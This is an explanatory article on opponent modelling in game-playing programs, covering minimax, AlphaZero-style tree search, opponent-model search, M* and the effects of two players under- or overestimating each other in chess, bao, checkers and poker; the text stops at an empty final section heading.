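# Opponent modelling in self-play search: what happens when both players assume the other is weaker or stronger than it is

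## How a game program chooses a move and what it assumes about the opponent

In programs that play board games, opponent modelling means giving the program a rule for predicting the other player's replies. Any program that looks ahead needs such a rule, because every second move in each sequence it examines is the opponent's. The usual rule is that the opponent will choose the move the program would choose in its place. If a programmer changes the rule to predict weaker or stronger replies, the program will sometimes play different moves.

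Both players can be wrong about each other at once. Suppose two identical chess programs, or engines, each spend 1,000 steps of search on every move, but search as if the other stopped after five. Each engine then tries moves that work only if the other makes a mistake, and the other makes fewer mistakes than it assumes. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, had a chess engine play games of this kind against itself to produce training data for neural networks. Neither copy can gain on the other in the long run, since they are identical, but the moves may get worse and the share of draws may fall. How much the games change depends on how a program uses its prediction of the opponent's replies to choose a move.

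### The game tree and minimax

A game tree has the current position at its root, a branch for every legal move, then a branch for every reply, and so on to the end of the game. One turn by one player is called a ply. In *Games*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Illinois, Fleck assumes about 35 moves in a chess position and perhaps 100 plies in a game, which gives a full tree of about 10^154 positions. No computer can build a tree that large, so a program examines part of it and estimates the value of the positions where it stops.

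Minimax is the classic way to use those values to choose a move. Consider a tree with two moves, A and B, and two replies to each. The values run from −1 (the player choosing between A and B loses) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (that player wins).

| Move | Value after the opponent's better reply | Value after the opponent's worse reply | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.2 | 0 |
| B | −0.4 | +0.9 | −0.4 |

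Chess is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, so the opponent's best reply is the one with the lowest number. Each move is therefore worth the minimum over its replies, and the player chooses the move with the highest minimum, which is A. In a deeper tree, the program works up from the bottom level by level, taking the minimum at the opponent's turns and the maximum at its own. If the search reaches the end of every line, the number at the root is the true minimax value of the position, the result of perfect play by both sides; otherwise it is an estimate.

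Move B is a trap move. It is worse than A against the correct reply and much better against the mistake.

### Tree search with a neural network

For at least four decades, the strongest chess programs used minimax with alpha-beta pruning, a shortcut that skips branches that cannot affect the result. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes DeepMind's program AlphaZero, which is instead built around a neural network. For any position, the network gives a prior, which is a probability for each legal move before any search, and a value between −1 and +1, which estimates the final result.

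The search grows a tree by one position at a time. Each pass starts at the root and follows moves down through the tree until it reaches a position that is not there yet. The program adds that position, runs the network on it, and carries the value back up the path, where it updates a running average at every position it passed. Such a pass is a visit; some authors write "node" or "playout" instead. On the way down, at each position s, the program follows the move a with the highest value of

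Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

In the PUCT rule, Q(s, a) is the average value, for the player to move at s, of the positions that earlier visits reached through move a. P(s, a) is the network's prior for the move. N(s, a) is the number of visits that have gone through the move, and N(s) is the number through all moves at s. The constant c sets how much weight unexplored moves get.

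Suppose, as an invented example, that c is 1.5 and the search has visited a position 100 times. The most-visited move has a prior of 0.5, 80 visits and an average of 0.10, so its two terms add up to 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19. Another move has a prior of 0.1, 4 visits and an average of 0. Its total is 0 + 0.30 = 0.30, so the search visits it next. Its second term shrinks with every visit. If the results are bad, its average also drops and the search returns to the most-visited move.

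In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game programs, Plaat (2026) distinguishes alpha-beta from Monte Carlo tree search by how they pass values up the tree. Alpha-beta uses the minimax value, while Monte Carlo tree search uses an average. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network because the network's errors tend to cancel over a large subtree, whereas minimax carries the biggest errors to the root.

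Averaging also means that a search that has spent little effort on the opponent's replies in effect assumes a careless opponent. Suppose the search has visited move B in the table ten times, six times with the good reply and four times with the mistake. B's average is +0.12, which is better than the +0.08 that A would have with the same split. After 100 visits, with 95 on the good reply, B's average has fallen to about −0.34. The average approaches the minimax value only as visits accumulate on the opponent's best reply.

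When the search has used all its visits, the program chooses a move from the visit counts at the root. In competition it plays the most visited move. For training it draws a move at random, with probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the move's visit count and τ is the sampling temperature. If three moves have 600, 300 and 100 visits, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. A temperature of 0.5 gives about 78, 20 and 2 per cent, and near zero the first move is virtually certain. Temperature does not affect the search that produces these counts. Raising it makes games more varied but weakens play, because the program chooses inferior moves more often.

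AlphaZero learned chess from self-play alone. One network, starting from random settings, chose the moves for both sides, using 800 search visits per move. After each game, the training procedure adjusts the network to bring its value closer to the result (−1, 0 or +1) and its priors closer to the search's visit counts. The improved network then plays the next games. Silver and colleagues ran this loop for 44 million games of chess. To vary the games, they added random noise to the priors at the root and chose moves at random in proportion to their visit counts. In a later study of chess variants, *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues chose moves this way for the first 30 plies of each training game and played the top move after that.

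### The opponent inside the search

In this procedure, the program uses itself as the model of its opponent, with no separate description of the other player. At every second level of the tree, where the opponent moves, the program applies the same PUCT rule with the same network to look for moves that are good for the other side. Silver and colleagues therefore describe the search as a series of simulated games of self-play.

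The opponent simulated in the search tree searches somewhat less than a real opponent running the same program. If 600 of 1,000 visits pass through a move, the replies to it share about 600 visits, while the real opponent will spend a new 1,000 on its turn. But both have the same knowledge and blind spots, so it is fair to treat them as roughly equal.

This default guarantees the player a minimum result without requiring any knowledge of the opponent. The minimax value of a move is the lowest value that any reply can bring about, so a player who chooses the move with the highest minimax value will get at least that much whatever the opponent does. In the small tree above, A secures a draw against a world champion or a beginner, and a beginner may well give away more. This minimax guarantee depends on the game being zero-sum, so that an opponent who departs from the best reply can only hurt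 themselves.

The guarantee is exact only if the values are exact. A chess engine works with estimates, so an opponent who sees further may find a reply that the search wrongly dismissed. The guarantee is also only a minimum, and another move may do better against a weak opponent. Against someone who chose replies by tossing a coin, A would average 0.1 and B would average 0.25. Fleck gives the usual advice that minimax is the best choice even against weak opponents, unless one has special insight into how they go wrong.

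Every move that keeps a draw has a minimax value of 0, whether it leads to an easy endgame or to a position where the opponent must find ten difficult moves in a row. A program using perfect minimax therefore has no basis for preferring the second, though a human master playing a novice would choose it.

### True and assumed strength

A player's true strength is how well it plays. Its assumed strength is how well its opponent, when searching, assumes it will reply. For engines that share a network, visits per move are a convenient measure of both, since more visits mean stronger play. In the opening example, each engine has a true strength of 1,000 visits and an assumed strength of five.

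With two players there are two assumptions, and each can be too low, correct or too high.

| | B's assumption about A is too low | B's assumption about A is correct | B's assumption about A is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A's assumption about B is too low** | Mutual underestimation | Only A underestimates | A underestimates, B overestimates |
| **A's assumption about B is correct** | Only B underestimates | Both correct | Only B overestimates |
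| **A's assumption about B is too high** | A overestimates, B underestimates | Only A overestimates | Mutual overestimation |

Ordinary self-play belongs in the middle cell of the table. The standard search assumes that the opponent is as strong as the player, which is correct only when the two are equal. When a strong engine plays a weak one and both run the standard search, the strong engine overestimates its opponent and the weak engine underestimates its opponent. The pair therefore falls in a corner of the table even though nobody changed a setting.

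An engine's assumption about its opponent also somewhat affects its own true strength. An engine that chooses moves that rely on the opponent's mistakes plays worse against correct replies than the same engine with the same number of visits and the standard assumption. So when both engines underestimate each other, each faces a weaker opponent than usual, but one still much stronger than its search assumes.

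### Elo ratings and draws

Chess players and programmers measure strength on the Elo scale, on which only the differences between ratings are meaningful. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Conversely, a score of S corresponds to a rating difference of 400 × log10(S / (1 − S)).

One of Joshi's matches, between two versions of a chess engine, ended with 37 wins, 46 draws and 17 losses for one version. That is 60 points out of 100, which the formula converts to a lead of 70 Elo. The conversion table of the world chess federation, FIDE (2023), uses a slightly different curve and gives 72 for the same score and 193 for 75 per cent. A hundred games give only a rough estimate, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for this match runs from about 20 to about 120 Elo.

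An Elo rating difference depends on the total score, not on the mix of wins, draws and losses behind it. A score of 60 per cent over 100 games may mean 60 wins and 40 losses, or 20 wins and 80 draws. Results between strong engines are usually closer to the second, so a clearly superior engine can have only a modest rating lead. AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion engine, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none, which amounts to a lead of only 100 points.

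Draws dominate because chess is very probably a draw with best play. Nobody has proved this, but evidence from engines supports it, since they draw more often when they play better. Tomašev and colleagues had AlphaZero play itself at one second and at one minute per move, and the share of draws was higher at one minute in classical chess and in all nine variants they tried. White's score in classical chess fell from 51.8 to 50.8 per cent with the longer time. Stockfish 16.1 drew 93.8 per cent of 500 games against itself from balanced openings in a test reported in the TalkChess forum thread *HERT book is drawish*. The much older Stockfish 11 drew 71.4 per cent.

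TCEC, the Top Chess Engine Championship, estimates that closely matched engines draw nearly 90 per cent of games at long time controls if the openings are fair, so it starts its top-level games from positions that favour one side. The organisers chose openings on the edge between a win and a draw for the 2025 final, according to Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025). The next final, in 2026, had 36 draws in 100 games, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, compared with 81 in some finals of the late 2010s.

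The decisive-to-drawn ratio, which is wins plus losses divided by draws, is a useful summary of self-play from the normal starting position. Joshi measured a ratio of 0.05, or about 95 draws in every 100 games, for standard tree search at 1,000 visits and a low temperature. If the starting position is a draw with perfect play, a decisive game must contain at least one mistake that gave the draw away, so a rise in the ratio suggests that at least one side is playing worse. This inference doesn't hold for TCEC's lopsided openings, because one side may be winning before the engines make a move.

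## How an assumed opponent changes the chosen move

Take a game in which the margin of victory counts, as it can in Go. A player must choose between a safe move and a trap move. The safe move leads to a margin of 0 whatever the opponent replies. The trap move leads to −2 if the opponent finds the refutation and to +4 if the opponent makes a mistake. If p is the probability of the mistake, the trap move is worth on average

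4p − 2(1 − p) = 6p − 2

The trap gains points on average only if p, the probability that the opponent falls for it, is greater than 1/3. In general, a trap that loses L points when it fails and gains G points when it works breaks even at p = L / (L + G). For example, a trap that loses 1 point when it fails and gains 9 when it works breaks even if the opponent falls for it one time in ten.

The player chooses a move using an assumed error rate, which may be far from the true one. If the player assumes 0.6, the trap seems to be worth +1.6, and the player sets it. If the true rate is 0.1, the average result is −1.4. If the player instead assumes 0.1 and the true rate is 0.6, the trap seems to be worth −1.4, so the player makes the safe move and gets 0 when the trap would have averaged +1.6.

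A player who underestimated the opponent lost something that the safe move guaranteed, while one who overestimated the opponent only missed a possible gain. A wrong estimate does harm only when the assumed and true rates lie on opposite sides of 1/3. A player who assumes a rate of 0.6 when the true rate is 0.4 averages +0.4 instead of the expected +1.6, but has still chosen the better move.

A game program that weighs traps in this way needs a rule for setting the error rate at each of the opponent's turns. Donkers's Maastricht doctoral thesis, *Searching with Opponent Models* (2003), describes a rule that Reibman and Ballard proposed in 1983. The program ranks the opponent's replies from best to worst and gives the reply of rank r a probability proportional to (1 − s)^(r − 1), where s is the opponent's skill, between 0 and 1. When s is 1, the opponent always finds the best reply, and when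 s is near 0, it chooses almost at random. With two replies, the probability of a mistake is (1 − s) / (2 − s), which is above 1/3 when s is below 0.5. A program with this rule would therefore set the trap above for any opponent it rated below 0.5.

The program can't tell from a reply's rank how hard the reply is to find. Under this rule, an opponent who only has to recapture a piece errs as often as one who has to see ten moves ahead. Donkers knew of no case of the rule being used in practical play.

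### Opponent-model search

In 1993, research groups in Maastricht and Haifa independently proposed predicting the opponent's actual reply instead of a probability. Their method uses the opponent's evaluation function, the formula a program uses to score positions where its search stops. The Maastricht group (Iida, Uiterwijk and colleagues, 1993) called it opponent-model search and meant it for outwitting a fallible opponent by anticipating its errors. The player must have complete knowledge of the opponent's strategy, and the opponent's evaluation function must contain all of that strategy (Iida, Kotani and Uiterwijk, 1996, *Tutoring Strategies in Game-Tree Search*).

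The search computes two values for each position. It uses the first, the minimax value under the opponent's evaluation function, only to predict the opponent's replies. The second is the player's own value. When the player is to move, this is the highest value among the available moves, as in minimax. When the opponent is to move, the search finds the opponent's best reply according to the first value and takes the player's value for that reply, even if another reply would hurt the player more.

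In an invented example, the player can choose a safe move A, worth 0, or a move B. The opponent can answer B with x or y, and the player then has one more move. All values are from the player's point of view, so the opponent prefers low values in its own column.

| Line after B | Player's evaluation | Opponent's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| x, then x1 | −2 | −3 |
| x, then x2 | −4 | +1 |
| y, then y1 | +4 | −1 |
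| y, then y2 | +1 | −2 |

Ordinary minimax uses only the player's column. The player would answer x with x1, worth −2, and y with y1, worth +4. The opponent would therefore choose x, which makes B worth −2, so the player chooses A.

Opponent-model search predicts the opponent's reply from the values in the opponent's column. In that column, the player's best move after x is x2, worth +1, and after y is y1, worth −1. The opponent prefers the lower value, so the search predicts y. In the player's column, y is worth +4, so the search chooses B.

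Iida and his colleagues defined two quantities for such a choice. The possible gain is the opponent-model value minus the minimax value, here 4 − 0 = 4. The risk is what the player loses, compared with minimax, if the opponent turns out to use the player's evaluation function. The opponent would then reply x, so the risk is 0 − (−2) = 2. These are also the gain and risk of the trap move at the start of the section, but the program now treats the mistake as certain, so any positive gain looks worth taking.

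Donkers proved that, for a wide family of opponent-modelling methods, the root value is never lower than the minimax value. But a higher value is only a forecast that depends on the prediction of the opponent's moves and on the player's own evaluation.

An opponent may be weaker only because it searches less deeply, even with the same evaluation function. Iida and colleagues observed that an impetuous opponent has the same disadvantage as one with a shallower search. In a special case of the method, both sides share an evaluation function, but the player searches D plies and the opponent searches d, where d is at least two smaller than D, so d directly sets the opponent's assumed strength.

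### Models inside models

In the example, the opponent predicts that the player would answer x with x2 because it assumes the player scores positions the same way it does. An opponent who knew the player better would not make that mistake. *The M\* Algorithm* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1994) therefore defines a player as a strategy paired with a model of the opponent. A strategy consists of an evaluation function and a search depth. The model is itself a player, with its own strategy and possibly its own opponent model, and the chain ends with a player who uses ordinary minimax.

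M* is a search for players of this kind. With no opponent model it is minimax and chooses A in the table, and with one model it is opponent-model search and chooses B. Now suppose, at the next level, that the opponent knows the player's evaluation function. The opponent then foresees that the player will answer x with x1, which the player scores at −2, rather than x2, which it scores at −4. The opponent scores x1 at −3 and prefers this to the −1 it would get after y, so it replies x. B is then worth −2 to the player, and M* chooses A again.

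More levels don't by themselves make the player stronger. If the opponent assumes that both sides evaluate alike, the one-level player correctly chooses B and gets 4, while the two-level player avoids B and misses that gain. If the opponent knows the player's evaluation, the one-level player still chooses B and gets −2. The player needs exactly one level more than the opponent has, and its model must be correct at every level.

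### Why these searches are slow

Alpha-beta pruning gives ordinary minimax much of its power, but opponent models prevent most of it. Suppose the search has found that move A is worth 0 and that reply x holds move B to −2. Alpha-beta stops examining B there, because other replies can only make B worse. With an opponent model, the search must also examine reply y, because the opponent may prefer it and it may be worth +4 to the player.

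The search can still prune some moves. Suppose it has already found that y is worth −1 to the opponent and then finds that x allows x2, worth +1. The opponent will avoid x, so the search can skip the other moves after x. This works when there is one opponent model and that opponent uses plain minimax.

Pruning at the opponent's turns needs a limit on how much the two evaluation functions can disagree. Suppose they never differ by more than 1, and the player scores one reply to B at −2. The opponent then scores that reply at −1 or lower. It will only choose a reply it scores at least that low, and the player must score any such reply at 0 or lower. If A is worth at least 0, B cannot beat it, so the search can drop B. *Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1996) proves a sufficient condition for pruning, and its algorithms use bounds of this kind. However,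 when the two functions nearly agree, the player has little to exploit.

On randomly generated trees, Donkers's more efficient version of opponent-model search evaluated on average two to four times as many positions as alpha-beta. In most cases, this means it searches at most one ply less deep in the same amount of time. When he built it into the chess program Crafty, it did search about one ply less deep. The work done by the original M* algorithm also grows exponentially with the number of nested models.

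### What a correct model gained

Carmel and Markovitch tested M* in checkers with a single level of modelling and a fixed number of position evaluations per move. They varied how much the players differed in search depth and evaluation function quality, then introduced errors into the M* player's model of its opponent's depth and function. With a correct model, M* beat alpha-beta by a small but statistically significant amount, and its advantage grew with the difference between the players. The advantage shrank when both players could evaluate more positions, and a wrong model could make M* play worse.

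Part of the gain may have come from the way the players scored positions. Both used their own material advantage minus 0.004 times the number of pieces on the board, so both favoured fewer pieces. Ordinary minimax reverses the sign of the whole formula for the opponent, which wrongly treats the opponent as favouring more pieces. A correct opponent model removed that error. Donkers argues that the setting is better described as a not quite zero-sum game in which each player knows the other's preferences than as one player exploiting another's weakness.

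In Othello, Gao and colleagues (2001) gave a program perfect knowledge of an opponent that used the same evaluation function but searched less deeply. The program's advantage over minimax at the same depth grew with the gap between its search depth and the opponent's, but was at most 4 per cent. The samples were too small for statistical significance, and the program had no time limit, so the experiment did not account for the extra time its search took.

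The experimenters gave these players their models. Carmel and Markovitch also wrote an algorithm that infers an opponent's search depth and evaluation function from its past moves. After a few examples, its predictions matched the opponent's choices almost perfectly, provided the opponent never changed and the algorithm's list of features included every feature the opponent used. A human opponent, or a program that adapts, would meet neither condition.

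### What a wrong judgement costs

The obvious danger is mispredicting the opponent, which can happen even when the player has a perfect copy of the opponent's evaluation function. If both sides search six plies, the player has only five left after its own move to predict the reply, but the opponent will search six to choose it. The two searches sometimes favour different moves.

Donkers also found that opponent-model search can choose a bad move even when it predicts the opponent's reply correctly. Suppose the player can choose A, worth 0, or B, which the opponent can answer with x, worth −1 to the player, or y, truly worth −2. The player's evaluation function wrongly scores y at +4, while the opponent scores both replies correctly. Minimax assumes that the opponent shares the player's error and would avoid y, so it values B at −1 and chooses A. Opponent-model search correctly predicts y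 but still scores it at +4, so the player mistakes the opponent's good move for a blunder, chooses B and gets −2.

The size of the error matters. If the player scored y at +40, minimax would still value B at −1, because it assumes the opponent will pick the lower number. Opponent-model search would value B at +40 and prefer it to almost anything else in the tree. Donkers calls such a position an attractor. A search for positions the opponent misjudges will also find positions the player misjudges, and it cannot distinguish between the two.

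The effect was large in Lines of Action, a board game in which each side tries to connect all its pieces. Donkers matched a neural-network evaluation function against a much simpler one over 60 games at each search depth. At five plies, the network won 42–18 when both sides used alpha-beta, but lost 14–46 when it used opponent-model search with an exact copy of the opponent's evaluation function.

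As a safeguard, Donkers proposed a condition on the pair of evaluation functions, called admissibility. The player's function must evaluate positions more accurately overall, and it may overrate a position only if the opponent's function does too. One way to come close to meeting this condition is to build the opponent's function by removing knowledge from the player's own, such as the ability to recognise a certain kind of threat. The condition is hard to meet because a player that knew which positions it overrated would correct its evaluations of them.

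Donkers tested opponent-model search in the chess endgame of king and queen against king and rook, where its assumptions could hold exactly because a database gives the true value of every position. The program with the rook was losing, but it had the database and a copy of its opponent's evaluation function. It used both to choose, among the moves that resisted longest against perfect play, those likely to mislead an opponent without the database. From one starting position, opponent-model search lengthened the average game from 37.4 moves to as many as 42.2. From another, most settings shortened the average game, in one case from 40.3 moves to 36.4.

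The two starting positions become mirror images of each other after the first moves that all the games shared, so their theoretical difficulty was the same. Donkers suspected a quirk in Crafty's evaluation function. Each setting had only 20 games, but several differences in both directions were statistically significant. Even with a perfect evaluation of one's own positions and an exact copy of the opponent's function, the method was evidently unreliable.

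His largest comparison used bao, an East African game in which players sow stones around a board and try to leave the opponent without a move. Five evaluation functions played each other in every pairing. The second player always used alpha-beta at six plies, while the first player's search varied. In the table, "prediction" is the number of plies, counted from the opponent's turn, that the first player searched to predict the opponent's next reply.

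| First player's search | Own depth | Prediction | Wins in 2,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta | 6 | – | 986 |
| Alpha-beta | 8 | – | 1,265 |
| Opponent-model | 6 | 5 | 999 |
| Opponent-model | 8 | 5 | 1,197 |
| Opponent-model | 6 | 6 | 1,057 |
| Opponent-model | 8 | 6 | 1,367 |
| Opponent-model, only between moves of equal minimax value | 6 | 5 | 1,074 |

At equal depth, using an exact copy of the opponent's evaluation function added 13 wins, which could easily be chance. Searching two plies deeper with ordinary alpha-beta added 279. The best result required both the extra depth and a prediction as deep as the opponent's real search, and it beat the deeper alpha-beta search by 102 wins, or about 5 percentage points. No time limit applied, so even that figure overstates the benefit of opponent modelling.

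### Limiting the damage

In the last row of the table, the player takes the precaution of consulting the model only to choose between moves with the same minimax value, so it gives up nothing if its estimates of those values are right. This rule still gained 88 wins over plain alpha-beta. A looser version, which Jansen used in the early 1990s, lets the program choose a move up to a fixed amount worse than the best one. In the queen-against-rook endgame, his program using this version did better against human players than programs that always defended perfectly.

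As another precaution, Carmel and Markovitch's variant of M* allows for error in the model up to a given bound. In the table of lines x and y, the opponent scores x at +1 and y at −1. If each score may be off by 0.5, the opponent will still choose y. If each may be off by more than 1, the opponent might prefer either reply, so the search must assume the one that is worse for the player. As the bound grows, the method turns into minimax.

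Probabilistic opponent-model search, which Donkers developed with colleagues in Maastricht, replaces the single opponent with several types. Each type has a probability and plays minimax with an evaluation function. One type always uses the player's evaluation function, and each of the others has its own. At the opponent's turns, the search finds the reply each type would make and averages the player's values for those replies, weighted by the types' probabilities.

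In Donkers's example, one root move is worth 7 to the player against either type of opponent. After another move, the type that judges positions as the player does would choose a reply worth 6, and the other type would choose a reply worth 8. If the probabilities of these types are 0.3 and 0.7, the second move is worth 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4, so the player prefers it. The two moves are worth the same when both types are equally likely. The rule from the start of the section also applies here, with uncertainty about the opponent's type in place of the error rate.

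Including the player's own function among the opponent types also weakens the attractors. In Lines of Action at five plies, alpha-beta had won its match 42–18 and opponent-model search had lost 14–46. Giving each type a probability of one half produced a 30–30 draw, which recovered part of the loss but did not improve on alpha-beta. Between two neural networks of more similar quality, the method improved on alpha-beta's results from 33–27 to 49–11 at four plies and from 20–40 to 36–24 at five.

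In these matches, one of the opponent types was an exact copy of the opponent. The bao tests were more realistic because the opponent used an evaluation function that none of the types had. Donkers first estimated the type probabilities that best predicted this opponent's moves. For one pair of types, the estimated probability of the type with the player's own evaluation function was 63 per cent. In games from early starting positions, the player won 40.7 per cent with that probability, 44.6 per cent with a probability of 80 per cent, and 41.3 per cent with ordinary minimax.

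So the most accurate opponent model did not produce the best play. Donkers suggests that the extra weight on the player's own evaluation function offsets the player's overestimates. With that weight, the search relies less on the opponent's mistakes than the evidence about the opponent alone would justify. The gain over minimax was small, and the amount of computation relative to alpha-beta grew exponentially with search depth.

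*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) made the compromise adjustable in poker, where players cannot see each other's cards. The method starts with a model of how the opponent plays, then solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability w and may play freely the rest of the time. The player's strategy in that solution is called a restricted Nash response. When w is 0, it is an equilibrium strategy, the counterpart of minimax, which limits what any opponent can win. When w is 1, it is the best response to the model, but it may lose heavily to a different opponent.

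This idea gives a stricter rule for the trap move. Suppose the modelled opponent errs with probability 0.6, but the real opponent follows the model only with probability w and otherwise always finds the refutation. The overall error rate is then 0.6w, so the trap is worth playing only if w exceeds 5/9, about 0.56. In poker, the solution usually mixes several actions, so the strategy can shift more gradually as w changes. In tests on two-player Texas hold 'em, the resulting strategies still exploited the modelled opponent and were far safer than best responses to the model if the model was wrong.

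### Whether two-player games need opponent models

Sturtevant and Bowling (2006), in *Robust Game Play Against Unknown Opponents*, found the limited success of opponent modelling unsurprising. In their view, two-player zero-sum games need it least because minimax, the method with the strongest guarantee, is already available. The gain from an opponent model also does not make up for the search depth lost when alpha-beta can no longer prune.

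The measurements mostly support them. In a 1970 test, Slagle and Dixon gave a program for kalah, a simpler relative of bao, a bonus for positions with several good moves. It won by an average of 0.21 stones, whereas searching one ply deeper was worth 1.61. The bao results from three decades later also support them, and in checkers the advantage of M* shrank as the players' resources grew.

Sturtevant and Bowling studied a three-player version of the card game Spades, in which minimax offers no comparable guarantee. Players bid on how many tricks they will take, and taking too many is eventually penalised. Some programs tried to take as many tricks as possible, while others tried not to exceed their bids. The cautious programs won 74.7 per cent of 600 games when both types modelled each other correctly. They won 53.5 per cent when they wrongly assumed that the other type was cautious too,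 and 44.0 per cent when the other type also modelled them wrongly.

The argument about depth is weakest for moves of equal minimax value, because deeper search cannot distinguish them. Sturtevant and Bowling give an example from checkers, in which the program Chinook played into an obvious draw from a position that human observers thought it was winning. Chinook had proved that the position was a draw, but it had no way to choose the drawing line in which its opponent was most likely to go wrong. The only drawback of using an opponent model there would have been the extra computing time.

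Jansen's endgame program and the tie-breaking rule in bao gained from opponent modelling when the player was already in a lost position or was choosing among equally good moves. Donkers and van den Herik (2004), in *Opponent Models in Games*, concluded that the methods can succeed, though under severe conditions. In all their experiments only one player had a model of the other, and they proposed studying games in which both players have one as the next step.

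## What follows when both players misjudge each other

Suppose two equal players, A and B, each face the earlier trap choice once. A trap gains 4 points if the opponent errs and loses 2 if not. Each player assumes the other has an error rate of 0.6 when the true rate is 0.1, so each sets a trap and loses 1.4 points on average by doing so.

In this zero-sum game, A gives B an average of 1.4 points and B gives A the same, so the average margin is 0. The margin would also be 0 if both played safe, so the score of a long match does not show that either player is making a mistake.

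The spread of the results does change. If both players play safe, every game ends level. If both set the trap, 82 per cent of games still end level, because both traps fail (81 per cent) or both work (1 per cent). In the other 18 per cent, only one trap works, and the player who set it wins by 6 points. A single trap has a variance of 0.1 × 4² + 0.9 × 2² − 1.4² = 3.24, so the margin between two independent traps has a variance of 6.48 and a standard deviation of about 2.5 points.

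The mistake becomes obvious against a third player, C, who is as strong as A and B but knows the true error rate. C plays safe while A sets the trap, so A loses by 2 points in nine games out of ten and wins by 4 in the tenth, for an average of −1.4 points a game. B could also discover the mistake without C, because B would gain an average of 1.4 points a game by playing safe while A kept setting traps.

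In chess, a small advantage is usually not enough to win, and a larger winning advantage earns nothing extra. Suppose a game is a draw unless one player leads by at least 10 points. If A and B set one trap each, every game is a draw. If they set ten each, about 24 per cent of games have a winner, and A and B win equally often. If A sets ten traps against C, A loses about 74 per cent of games and almost never wins. The share of decisive games can therefore reveal mutual underestimation, as it did in Joshi's self-play experiments, but a match against a well-informed opponent reveals it more clearly.

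Mutual overestimation has the opposite effect. If the true error rate is 0.6 but both players assume it is 0.1, both decline a trap that would have earned 1.6 points on average, and every game ends level. If both had judged correctly, 48 per cent of games would have had a winner.

| True error rate | Assumed error rate | Choice both players make | Games with a winner | Games with a winner if both judged correctly | Average margin against an informed equal |
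|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | Trap | 18% | 0% | −1.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | Safe move | 0% | 48% | −1.6 |

### When the losses do not cancel

The losses cancel only if the players are equally likely to fall for a trap. Suppose A errs with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.3, but each assumes the other errs with probability 0.6. A's trap then loses 0.2 points on average and B's loses 1.4, so mutual underestimation puts A, the stronger player, 1.2 points ahead. Mutual overestimation can hurt the stronger player, who has more to gain from setting traps. If A errs with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6, A would be 1.2 points ahead if both judged correctly. If each instead assumes the other errs with probability 0.1, both play safe and A loses that advantage.

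Cutler and Staelin, in *When it Pays to Think about the Competition, and When it Doesn’t*, simulated games between unequal players on randomly generated trees. Every turn offered two moves, and every position had a value between 0 and 1, which one player tried to raise and the other to lower. A player's skill was the number of turns it could see ahead, including the current one, and the stronger player saw at least two turns further than the weaker. Both players judged the other's skill correctly, one turn too low, or one turn too high. Cutler and Staelin used 2,000 trees for each combination of game length and correlation between early and later values.

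The weaker player's error made no difference. A player who sees four turns has three left after its own move, so it plays the same way against any opponent it believes can see three or more. In every combination, the stronger player did best with a correct estimate of its opponent, next best with an overestimate and worst with an underestimate. In the trap example, however, the weaker player's error is large enough to change its move, and the stronger player benefits.

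By the same reasoning, two equal players in this model who underestimated each other by one turn would play exactly as before. The error must be at least two turns to have any effect.

Misjudging the opponent did less harm the further the opponent looked ahead and the better early values predicted later ones. Underestimation also saved effort, because the stronger player could ignore lines it expected a short-sighted opponent to reject. Cutler and Staelin conclude that underestimation can be best overall if saving effort matters enough, whereas overestimation always takes more effort than a correct estimate and achieves less. They did not weigh effort against results, so their simulation cannot show how often underestimation would be best.

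The losses also need not cancel if the game is not zero-sum. In an invented example, two firms each consider a price cut that works only if the rival reacts slowly. If it works, the firm takes 4 from its rival. If it fails, the firm loses 2 to its customers, and the rival gets nothing. If the true probability of success is 0.1 and both firms cut prices, each loses an average of 1.4 on its own cut and 0.4 on its rival's. Each firm is therefore 1.8 worse off on average and can see the losses in its own accounts.

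*Less Risk, More Effort* (Jacober and Santos-Pinto, 2025) shows that the effect on risk can reverse when players also choose how hard to work. In the tournaments it analyses, players who overestimate their own ability may take less risk than rational players, and may then work harder. In the trap example, a player who underestimates the opponent can only take more risk, because risk is the player's only choice.

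### Beliefs about beliefs

When a player models its opponent, it matters both how often the opponent makes errors and whether the opponent knows that it makes them. Suppose A can take a guaranteed 1.3 points or play a move that gives B a choice. B can reply quietly, which gives A 1 point, or sharply, after which B must find a difficult move. A loses 2 points if B finds that move and gains 4 if B misses it. A believes that B will miss it with probability 0.6, so A values the sharp reply at 1.6 points.

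| What A believes about B | Reply A expects | A's value for the move | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is weak and knows it | Quiet | +1.0 | The certain 1.3 |
| B is weak and does not know it | Sharp | +1.6 | The move |

An opponent that knows it is weak avoids positions that require difficult moves, while one that doesn't know expects to find those moves and plays sharply. If the true error rate is 0.1, the real B is also right to play sharply and does so, and A averages −1.4 instead of the 1.3 it could have had. So two programs can assume the same error rate and still choose different moves.

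Opponent-model search treats the opponent as unaware of its own weakness. It models an opponent that plans by minimax and expects to play well by its own standards. In a tree search that averages results, however, the opponent's later mistakes lower the value of the earlier replies that lead to them. The modelled opponent therefore avoids those replies, as if it knew its weakness.

B may also know that A underestimates it. B would then give up as much as 1.4 points to reach a position that tempts A to set the trap. The losses no longer cancel, even between equal players, because B chooses when A will make the mistake. M*'s chain of opponent models can represent such beliefs to any depth. In Cutler and Staelin's simulations, knowing about the other player's bias changed nothing, but only because the one-turn bias was too small.

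People seem to follow these chains of reasoning only a short way. In *Limited Depth of Reasoning and Failure of Cascade Formation in the Laboratory*, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004) studied decisions in which subjects could buy information and also learn from other people's choices. The subjects bought too much information and used only short chains of reasoning, and their inferences became significantly noisier at higher levels of reasoning about others.

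### Precision and quantal response

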